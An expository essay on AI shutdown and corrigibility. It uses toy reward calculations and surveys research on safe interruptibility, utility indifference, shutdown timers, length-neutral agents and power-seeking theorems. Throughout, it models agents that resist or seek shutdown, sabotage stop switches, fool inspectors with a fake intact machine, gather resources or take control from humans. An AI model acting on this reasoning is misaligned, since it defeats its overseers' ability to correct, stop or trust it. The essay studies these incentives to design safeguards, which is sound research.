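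Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since an agent that seeks its own end would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that an agent that seeks shutdown might behave badly on purpose so that people shut it down, and might do serious harm to make sure that nobody could turn it back on. The agent in the table that strips the machine and leaves is a mild case.

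With a constant of −1, careful work earns exactly 0 a step, so the agent is indifferent to how long it runs. But it would still earn 2 by stripping the machine and calling for its stop. The agent's indifference to run length is also fragile. If the machine improves and careful work earns 0.1 more per step, the agent's future is worth 1 and it again has a reason to delay the stop. Thornley describes two theorems showing that an agent that can rank all its options is indifferent between a short run and a long one only when the two are exactly equal in value, and that any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

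### Finding out when the stop will come

An agent that can't change the stop may still give something up to learn about it, since recognizing its last step is worth 2 to it. If it has to check at every step, for instance by looking at the owner's calendar, it will give up at most 0.2 per step at a stop chance of 1/10, because it has to check ten times on average. At a stop chance of 1/100, it will give up at most 0.02. Longer runs therefore give the agent less reason to keep checking, although they give it more reason to try to delay the stop.

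An agent that knows the rolls in advance also has more reason to interfere with them. Suppose it can cancel a roll of the die by giving up 2 units of reward. If it doesn't know the result, canceling is worth only 1, since it saves a future worth 10 with probability 1/10, so the agent leaves the die alone. If it knows which roll will stop it, it can give up the 2 units only for that roll, and it then saves a future worth at least 10. Keeping the individual rolls secret therefore protects the stop as well as the machine.

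An owner may have good reasons to reveal the stopping time anyway, since an agent that knows when it will stop can write up its work. Orseau and Armstrong discuss interruptions that happen every night at 2 am or come with notice. They say the agent should accept these interruptions and also prepare for them, so that its current tasks suffer as little as possible. They think getting an agent to do this may need a completely different solution from the one they propose.

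The confidence that an agent gains from surviving can be misplaced. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is following falls toward zero, whatever the true chance. The only evidence against this estimate would be its own death, which it can't learn from. An agent with this belief would see little reason to use resources to delay being stopped. But the belief needn't extend to actions it hasn't tried. AIXI can go on believing that jumping off a cliff is deadly because it never jumps, and an agent might likewise avoid anything it thinks would make the owner stop it.

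### Learning as if interruptions never happened

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without having a concept of being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot is therefore rewarded for carrying boxes only about half the time, which gives it a reason to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

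"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't stop it from eventually learning to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The paper treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment, then chooses a learning rule that the override doesn't mislead.

Q-learning is a standard rule that already works. It keeps an estimate Q of the long-run value of each action in each state, and after each step it moves the estimate toward

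reward + γ · (the largest Q of any action in the next state).

The Q-learning estimate doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next, so an override doesn't enter into it. A related rule, Sarsa, uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. If a person forces that action, Sarsa counts the result as part of the task.

In a small example with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or take a route that gives 1 per step, worth 2. But that route leads through a state where a person interrupts the agent at least half the time and makes it take an action that gives no reward. With these interruptions included, the route is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay put. Q-learning still learns that the route is worth 2. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it learn from an action drawn from its own policy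 instead of the forced one.

Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data introduces a bias of its own, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains. Suppose an action leads to a good state worth 1 half the time and a bad state worth 0 the other half, and people interrupt nine out of ten runs that reach the bad state. After those runs are deleted, 91% of the remaining runs reach the good state. The agent then prefers this action to a safe one worth 0.7, although its true value is only 0.5, and people have to interrupt the agent more often.

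The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that interruptions leave it enough freedom to explore. A permanent stop breaks the first condition, because the agent can't leave it. The owner could extend the idea to permanent stops by compensating the agent at the stop with the value of the future it loses, an approach Stuart Armstrong developed under the name utility indifference. For the agent that discounts at 0.9, that future is worth 10 from the next step on if the machine is intact. With this compensation, care is worth 10 whether the stop chance is 0.1 or 0.05, so the agent has no reason to change that chance. It also has no reason to strip the machine, because it would get no compensation for a stripped one.

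But an agent that ignores its stop also fails to prepare for it. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2015 objection by Soares and colleagues that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. The agent that has to write up its work for a successor would never do so. Hudson adds that an agent might manipulate its own beliefs just before a stop to make the lost future look more valuable, which would increase its compensation.

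Safe interruptibility also depends on the training method. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether every algorithm can have this property, for example those that search directly for a good policy. Thornley and colleagues report a 2017 experiment by Leike and colleagues that supports this doubt. In a small test world, an agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, let people shut it down, while one trained with a policy-gradient method learned to resist.

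A more basic difficulty is that these rules change only what an agent learns from an interruption after it has happened. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, points out that they don't help with an agent that works out in advance that it has to keep running to achieve its goal. Such an agent would also have no reason to keep the special learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an ideal agent that learns any deterministic computable environment can be safely interruptible, and they offer this as a counterexample to the fear that very intelligent agents must resist interruption. But their agent doesn't have to reason about an off switch as an object in its world. Hudson similarly objects that the method works only where the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal.

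Hudson's own proposal is for agents that do foresee the stop and can refuse it without penalty. The designer rewards each action with the long-run value it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. For the machine and a discount factor of 0.9, careful work is worth 10 if the agent refuses, sabotaging the switch first is worth 9 because it lowers the value by 1, and stripping the machine is worth 3. So the agent does careful work, leaves the switch alone and accepts the stop to collect the bonus. This removes both incentives at once, and Hudson reports two successful experiments in small grid worlds. As with compensation, the drawback is that someone has to estimate what the machine will be worth later. Hudson also notes that the agent has no strict reason to avoid sabotage that doesn't lower its reward, so the owner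 has to ensure that disrupting the signal does lower it.

### Agents with no preference about length

Thornley takes a different approach to the fragile tie between short and long runs, suggesting that agents be trained to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

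Suppose one run lasts five steps and earns 5, and two others last ten steps and earn 9 and 10. The agent always picks 10 over 9, but it picks at random between the five-step run and either ten-step run. Scoring each run could not produce these choices, because the five-step run would have to tie with both ten-step runs, whose scores must differ. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley argues that they are quite ordinary, since a person can be torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, still be torn when the mint has chocolate chips, and yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

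Real agents choose between gambles over many possible lengths of time before being stopped. Thornley derives that, under some further conditions, the agent will act as if it were certain that it can't affect its chance of being stopped at any moment. Such an agent would refuse to give up 1 unit of reward to halve that chance, because it would end up with 1 unit less at every possible length.

The agent behaves as if one of the assumptions behind the equivalence were true. If the owner also rolls a die, the agent takes care of the machine for the usual reason. But if it knows that the run ends at step 10, it still strips the machine there, because it prefers 12 to 10 when comparing runs of ten steps. It would also still give up as much as 2 to find out which step is its last, since knowing this improves its total at every run length without changing the length. Thornley's proposal can therefore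 complement a random end but not replace it.

Thornley and colleagues tested a way of training such agents. An agent plays through the same small grid many times in a row, and each run pays less if the agent has often chosen that length before. In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · (value of the coin)/m,

where λ is 0.9, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. If there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in both of its first two runs, the multiplier in the third run is 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't see which run it is in or what it chose before, so it can't simply alternate. The researchers prove that its best policy is to choose each length equally often at random, and to collect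 as much as possible given the length.

In their main grid, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the end by four more. There are coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent has time to reach the most valuable one only if it presses the button. The researchers trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. They measured usefulness as the expected share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses both equally often.

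| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reward that falls for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always delayed the end. Their neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. The other agents pressed the button about half the time, then went for the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents and were only slightly less useful.

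The division by m is a weak point because, outside a small grid, the most an agent could earn in a run of a given length may be unknown. In a second grid, the researchers omitted the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. That threshold is fairly lenient, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time would meet it.

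These agents delay the end in half of their runs, which Thornley and colleagues count as a success because an agent that never pressed the button would prefer short runs and might give something up to be stopped sooner. They argue that an agent that leaves its length to chance in training won't give anything up to change the odds later, because this would be like flipping a coin to decide something and then making a sacrifice to bias the coin. But the experiment only tested choices between fixed lengths, where the agent could choose either without a sacrifice. It didn't test whether the agents would refuse to give something up for better odds of a longer run, which is what matters for shutdown. The researchers plan to test this in grids where the button works only some of the time.

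Their agents were also very simple, using a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. Thornley and colleagues still list neural networks as future work in their May 2026 revision. They expect the method to carry over to common policy-gradient algorithms, which would be an advantage over safe interruptibility. They accept that training for neutrality could fail for the same reasons as training for good goals, but they think neutrality is easier to teach because it is simple.

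The theory covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. It assumes that for every way of resisting a stop, the agent has a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every run length and better at one or more. If the agent can lower its chance of being stopped without giving anything up, the theory doesn't rule out its doing so, and the agent may choose at random whether to do it.

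Hudson objects that an agent that ignores its influence on the stop can let very unlikely events dominate its choices. Suppose the agent could trade in the machine for a payment of 50 at the next step, but knows that the trade would lead the owner to retire the agent before then in 999 cases out of 1,000. The agent evaluates the trade as if the chance of being stopped were still 0.1, so it values the trade at 45 and care at only 10. It makes the trade, which earns it 0.05 on average. The threat of retirement therefore can't discourage such an agent from behaving badly. This is a serious drawback, because that threat gives an ordinary agent a reason to behave well even when nobody has thought of forbidding a particular act.

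### An agent that cares only about today

Writers on shutdown often quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent with almost any task has a reason to stay on until it finishes. In 2022, Dalrymple replied with the essay *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*. Thornley and colleagues describe its proposal as a shutdown timer, in which the agent's goal covers only a limited time and the agent prefers to be off afterward.

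For this to work, the limit has to apply to the agent's horizon as well as its stopping time. If the owner plans to retire the agent after step 10 but later rewards would still count, the agent has a reason to seek an eleventh step, which is worth 1 to it. It has no reason to seek more steps if nothing after step 10 counts. The limit also caps what the agent can gain by resisting an earlier stop. At the start of step 6 it can still earn 7, from four careful steps and the parts, and at the start of step 10 it can earn only 3. With a random end, the future is worth 10 at every step, and the total reward of an agent that could cancel every stop would grow without bound.

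The drawback is that the agent again knows which step is its last, so it strips the machine at step 10. Thornley and colleagues worry instead that no time limit may be both long enough for the agent to do useful work and short enough to be safe.

Another objection is that an agent that prefers being off can never be completely sure that a shutdown will work, or that no copy of it will keep running. Suppose being off after the deadline is worth 100 to it, and it thinks the shutdown has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. It would then give up as much as 0.1 to remove the doubt, perhaps by building something that outlasts it and makes sure it is off. Even a gain this small may be worth pursuing for an agent that finishes its task at noon and has nothing else to do in the afternoon. A defender can reply that an agent earning 1 a step by running the machine would lose more than 0.1 by building such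 a thing, but that reply covers only the time when the agent still has work to do.

A designer could avoid this by giving the agent no preference about what happens after the deadline. Such an agent has no reason to check that it is off, but it also has no reason to switch itself off. If the owner's shutdown fails, the agent's goal doesn't determine what it will do next.

Making the horizon random gets the agent to take care of the machine, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist being retired. If each step has a 1/10 chance of being the last that counts, whether or not the agent keeps running, the agent has the same incentives as one that discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

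## Costs that fall after the stop

Even with a random end, the agent gives no weight to anything that happens after it stops. This matters more the longer an act's consequences take to arrive. Stripping the machine reduces the agent's reward from the next step onward, but many losses come later.

Suppose the machine needs a service at every step. The agent can skip one and use the time for something else, which earns it extra reward now. Ten steps after a skipped service, the machine needs a repair that costs 10, and whoever is running the machine at that point has to pay.

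### The same neglect at every step

If the agent knows the run ends at step 100, it bears the repair cost of a service it skips at step 90, because the repair comes ten steps later. If it skips a service at step 91, its successor bears that cost. The agent therefore counts the full cost through step 90 and none of it in the last ten steps.

Now suppose the end is random, with a 0.01 chance of stopping at each step, so the mean length is still 100 steps. At any step, the agent has a 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, chance of still running ten steps later. It therefore counts the repair as a cost of 9.04 instead of 10, so at every step it ignores about 9.6% of the cost.

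The average neglect is nearly the same, at 10% for the known end and 9.6% for the random one. In both cases, the successor bears the effects of the services the agent skipped in its last ten steps. A run with the known end has ten such steps, while a run with the random end has 9.56 on average because some runs stop before step 10.

The random end changes which gains tempt the agent. In the table, the net loss is the cost of all the repairs minus the extra reward from skipping, for the agent and its successor combined.

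| Extra reward per skipped service | Known end: services skipped | Net loss | Random end: services skipped on average | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 50 |

Spreading the neglect helps if the gain is below about 90% of the cost, because the agent then never skips a service, but it hurts if the gain is between 90% and 100%. When the gain is 9.5, the agent skips every service, earning 950 on average and paying 904 for repairs, and leaves about 96 in repair costs to its successor. The successor is no worse off than under the known end, but the machine breaks down ten times as often.

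An owner who doesn't know the gains will usually do better with the random end. Suppose the gain from skipping a service varies from step to step, with every value between 0 and 10 equally likely. Under the known end, the agent skips all of the last ten services, and the net loss averages 50. Under the random end, it skips about as many in total, but only those where the gain nearly covers the cost, so the net loss is about 4.6.

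The exception could easily arise if the cost is a penalty that the owner has set only slightly above the gain. The owner can then correct for the neglect by raising the penalty by 10.6%, since 1/0.904 is 1.106. If the end is known, no increase would work in the last ten steps, because the agent ignores a penalty of any size there, but the owner knows exactly which steps to watch.

The averages are close only if the delay is short compared with the run.

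| Delay before the cost | Average share ignored, known end at step 100 | Share ignored, stop chance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% | 1% |
| 10 steps | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 steps | 50% | 39% |
| 100 steps | 100% | 63% |
| 500 steps | 100% | 99.3% |

The random end is clearly better for a cost that arrives 100 steps later, because the agent gives that cost some weight instead of none. But a cost that arrives 500 steps later hardly affects the agent's choices under either ending.

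### Choosing the stop chance

The owner can reduce the neglect by lowering the stop chance h, but this also makes the agent plan further ahead in everything else it does. The last column below gives (1 − h)/h, the most reward the agent would give up for an upgrade that adds 1 to its reward at every later step.

| Stop chance | Mean length | Share of the repair cost ignored | Value of the upgrade |
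|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.6% | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 999 |

A high stop chance makes the agent impatient. At a stop chance of 0.1, it skips a service whenever skipping earns it more than 3.5. It also refuses an upgrade that costs 20, although the upgrade would earn that back in twenty steps and the machine may run for much longer.

Researchers often call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which here is the mean length of a run. Rewards after this point still count. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses the fact that rewards after a cut-off H can contribute at most γ^H times the largest possible total. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but this limit is still 37% at H = 100 and doesn't fall below 1% until H = 459.

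Designers sometimes want an impatient agent for reasons unrelated to stopping. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a lower discount factor can improve performance when the agent has little data, and show that for several learning methods, lowering it is equivalent to adding a penalty that discourages overfitting. *POMRL* (2022) builds on a 2015 analysis by Jiang and colleagues, in which the best planning horizon gets longer as the agent's model of its environment becomes more accurate. Designers will therefore probably want longer horizons for more capable agents, which could also do more with the extra time.

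An agent at the other extreme gives no weight to later steps. Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, call such an agent time-limited myopic and consider some types of myopic agent a possible route to safe AI. The standard example is an agent rewarded for imitating a person, which would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later. In the machine example, however, a myopic agent strips the machine at step 1. Whether such an agent is safe depends on whether its immediate reward accounts for the later harm.

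### Longer horizons and the pursuit of power

The value of the upgrade doesn't depend on what the agent acquires. If controlling the factory's electricity supply would also add 1 to the agent's reward at every later step, the agent would give up as much as 99 units of reward to get that control when the stop chance is 0.01, but only 9 when it is 0.1. A low stop chance therefore protects the machine but also makes resources more attractive to the agent.

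Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study how widely such incentives occur. They define the power of a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V(state) − reward in that state].

Subtracting the current reward leaves only what the agent can still affect, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state then has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

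They treat shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, with its own reward, whereas the machine's agent gets nothing after it stops. Their agent tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown leaves it fewer options. To determine what "most" reward functions favor, they take any reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favor each action.

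Turner and colleagues prove one result that holds for every discount factor. If one action offers a copy of another action's options plus some extra ones, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned reward functions. But the copy must also match in timing, and they acknowledge that few environments meet such conditions. Their result on avoiding shutdown covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximize average reward per step over an endless run, which is the limit as the chance of stopping approaches zero. For agents that are merely very far-sighted, they conjecture but do not prove that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

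Between these cases, a longer horizon can make an agent more willing to accept a delay to get more options. For example, an agent might choose between settling immediately in one place and walking for ten steps without reward to reach nine other places, then settling in the best. Each place pays a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the draws. The best of nine draws averages 0.9, so the walk is worthwhile with probability 0.9 · γ¹⁰, where γ is the chance of continuing at each step. That probability is 31% at a stop chance of 0.1, 81% at 0.01 and 89% at 0.001.

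*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that can end human control for a one-off cost, and assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If people shut the agent down with probability 1% per step and its discount factor is 0.99, staying under human control is worth about 50 times its reward per step. Taking control is worth 99 times that reward, minus the cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the figures are 9.2 and 9, so the agent doesn't gain from taking control even if the cost is zero. This requires the lower discount factor to reflect a real preference for earlier rewards. If it only reflects a chance of being stopped, the agent may give up some reward to delay the stop.

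A high chance of stopping doesn't rule out power-seeking either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that which action gains the most power depends on the discount factor, and that short-sighted policies may gather power that is useful soon. A capable agent may also be able to do serious damage in a few steps.

Turner and colleagues caution that trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose reward functions at random. They also construct an environment in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results. It shows that in a small example with four places to stay, including shutdown, at least three quarters of the reassigned reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, instead of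 at least half. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals an agent might learn in training, although Turner has argued that trained policies don't optimize reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises several objections. One is that the claim that agents avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they seek enough power to disempower humanity, and that an agent could seek power in Turner's sense in order to help people. Another uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favor entering Dreamland. If agents would enter it, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If they wouldn't, because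 all the dream states are much alike, then we learn little from counting states about whether they would avoid shutdown. Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent whose training gave it particular values by reassigning its rewards.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees that the theorems rely on special assumptions, including that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney still finds some truth in the underlying claim and argues that it predicts behavior best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

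The assumption about discounted rewards matters less here, since the argument for random ends also depends on it. Thorstad's objections are more serious for the calculation with nine places, because that calculation also draws rewards at random. But they concern how many agents would want more resources. An agent that wants a resource that yields benefits over time will still give up more to get it when it expects to run longer. The owner therefore can't make the chance of stopping very low just so that the agent neglects later costs less.

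### Scoring the state the agent leaves behind

The neglect occurs because the agent assigns zero value to everything after the stop, so the owner could add a reward that depends on what is left. In the earlier example of the machine with a known end at step 10, the owner could give the agent a final reward F if the machine is intact after that step. At step 10, care is then worth 1 + F and stripping is worth 3, so the agent takes care if F is more than 2, even though it knows that this step is its last.

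If the machine will earn the next owner 50, then 50 is the right value for F, but any value above 2 protects the machine at this price. With F = 50, the agent would still strip the machine if the parts sold for more than 51, which would be the right choice because the parts would then be worth more than the machine. With a random end instead, at a stop chance of 1/10, the agent strips the machine for any price above 10, however much the next owner would earn from it.

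To discourage skipped services, the owner can subtract 10 from the final reward for each repair that is still to come. The agent then accounts for those repairs in full at every step. The owner can also tell the agent when it will stop, so that it can use its last step to write up its work.

This remedy needs a reliable valuation of the final state. Suppose the agent can strip the machine for 3, then spend 1 on an empty shell that passes the owner's inspection. It gets 2 + F, against 1 + F for care, so it strips the machine however large F is. If the inspector detects the shell with probability q, and the agent then forfeits F, care is better when q · F is more than 1. With F = 50, detecting one shell in fifty is enough to remove the gain, but with F = 3 the inspector has to detect one in three.

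The owner could also raise F above the machine's true value to make up for poor inspections. But the agent would then spend too much on preserving the machine, or on fooling the inspector.

The owner can wait for costs that arrive soon after the stop instead of estimating them. If the agent stops acting at step 100 but the owner settles its account at step 110, all the repair costs it caused will have arrived by then. This extends the agent's horizon beyond its stopping time. Waiting doesn't help much with damage that takes years to appear, since the owner must either wait that long or rely on a forecast.

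The owner can combine a rough valuation with a random end. If the parts sell for 100, a final reward of 50 makes care worth 1/h + 50, so the agent leaves the machine alone if the mean length, 1/h, is above 50 steps rather than above 100. The owner can then use a higher stop chance, which gives the agent less reason to gather resources.

### Treating a time limit as a truncation

In training, a program can estimate the value of continuing instead of relying on the owner to score the final state. Programmers distinguish between a termination, where the task really ends, and a truncation, where the program merely stops recording. Pardo and colleagues call their repair for the photo finish partial-episode bootstrapping. It moves the estimated value of an action toward

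- the reward alone, if the task has really ended;
- the reward + γ · (estimated value of the next state), otherwise, including when time runs out.

With γ = 0.9, an intact machine is worth 10 and a stripped one is worth nothing. At a cut-off after step 10, care is worth 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 and stripping is worth 3, so the agent learns to take care. The agent's estimate of an intact machine's value doesn't have to be very accurate in this example, since care is worth more than stripping whenever that estimate is above about 2.2.

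The agent can learn this value from its own experience. Suppose it has learned only that stripping earns 3, so it values an intact machine at 3. Care followed by stripping is then worth 1 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.7. Once it values the machine at 3.7, care is worth 4.33, and repeated updates raise the estimate toward 10. If γ is below 2/3, which is equivalent to a stop chance above 1/3, care never becomes worth more than stripping.

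So bootstrapping removes the cut-off but leaves the discounting. With γ = 0.99, the agent still ignores 9.6% of the cost of a repair ten steps later. But unlike with a random end, the designer can choose the discount factor and the length of runs separately. With γ = 0.999, the agent ignores only 1% of the repair cost, even if training runs last 100 steps. A random end with the same effect would require runs of 1,000 steps on average.

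Pardo and colleagues tested the method on their small grid with goals worth 50 and 20. Although each run lasted only three steps, the agent learned to go for the larger goal from anywhere, even from places too far away to reach it in one run. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training runs of 50 steps were usually long enough for only one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the agent trained with bootstrapping did far better than the standard one.

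The distinction is now common in training software. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that a program can easily use the next value in its memory as the value of continuing, when that value belongs to the start of the next run. In the machine example, this mistake would credit an agent that had just stripped its machine with the value of a new one. Stripping at the cut-off would then always earn 2 more than care, and the end-of-horizon incentive would return.

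Labeling an interruption as a termination can also create a new incentive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes experiments in which an expert could trigger an emergency stop. When the program treated this as a termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions at the expense of its task, even though the extra fine-tuning reward was zero throughout. The paper instead treats the stop as a truncation and keeps the next state in the value update. This resembles the learning rules for safe interruptibility and shares their drawback, since the agent has no reason to prepare for a real stop.

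The right label depends on what would happen next outside training. *ReBound* (2026), on training cars to drive, points out that ending a run at a collision leaves everything after the collision out of the learned value. That may be reasonable for a wrecked car, but not for one that can back away and drive on. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) explains that evaluators also underestimate policies that would have succeeded with more time when they count every robot task that runs out of time as a failure.

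Bootstrapping needs an accurate estimate of value beyond the cut-off, which is harder to get when costs are delayed. Suppose every training run starts with a fully serviced machine and lasts ten steps. A skipped service leads to a repair ten steps later, at step 11 at the earliest, so no run includes a repair. The agent then learns that skipping services costs nothing, and its value estimate at the cut-off also leaves out the repairs.

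Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that the agent explores enough to make reliable predictions. Here, some runs should start with machines that have missed several services. The agent must also be able to observe how many services a machine has missed and when, or it can't connect the repairs to the missed services.

Designers can also let training runs continue past the usual limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this and calculates how many extra steps keep the error from the missing rewards below a chosen size. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, reducing the largest possible error to 1% of the maximum discounted total takes 459 extra steps. In the repair example, ten extra steps would be enough to expose the agent to the cost of a skipped service.
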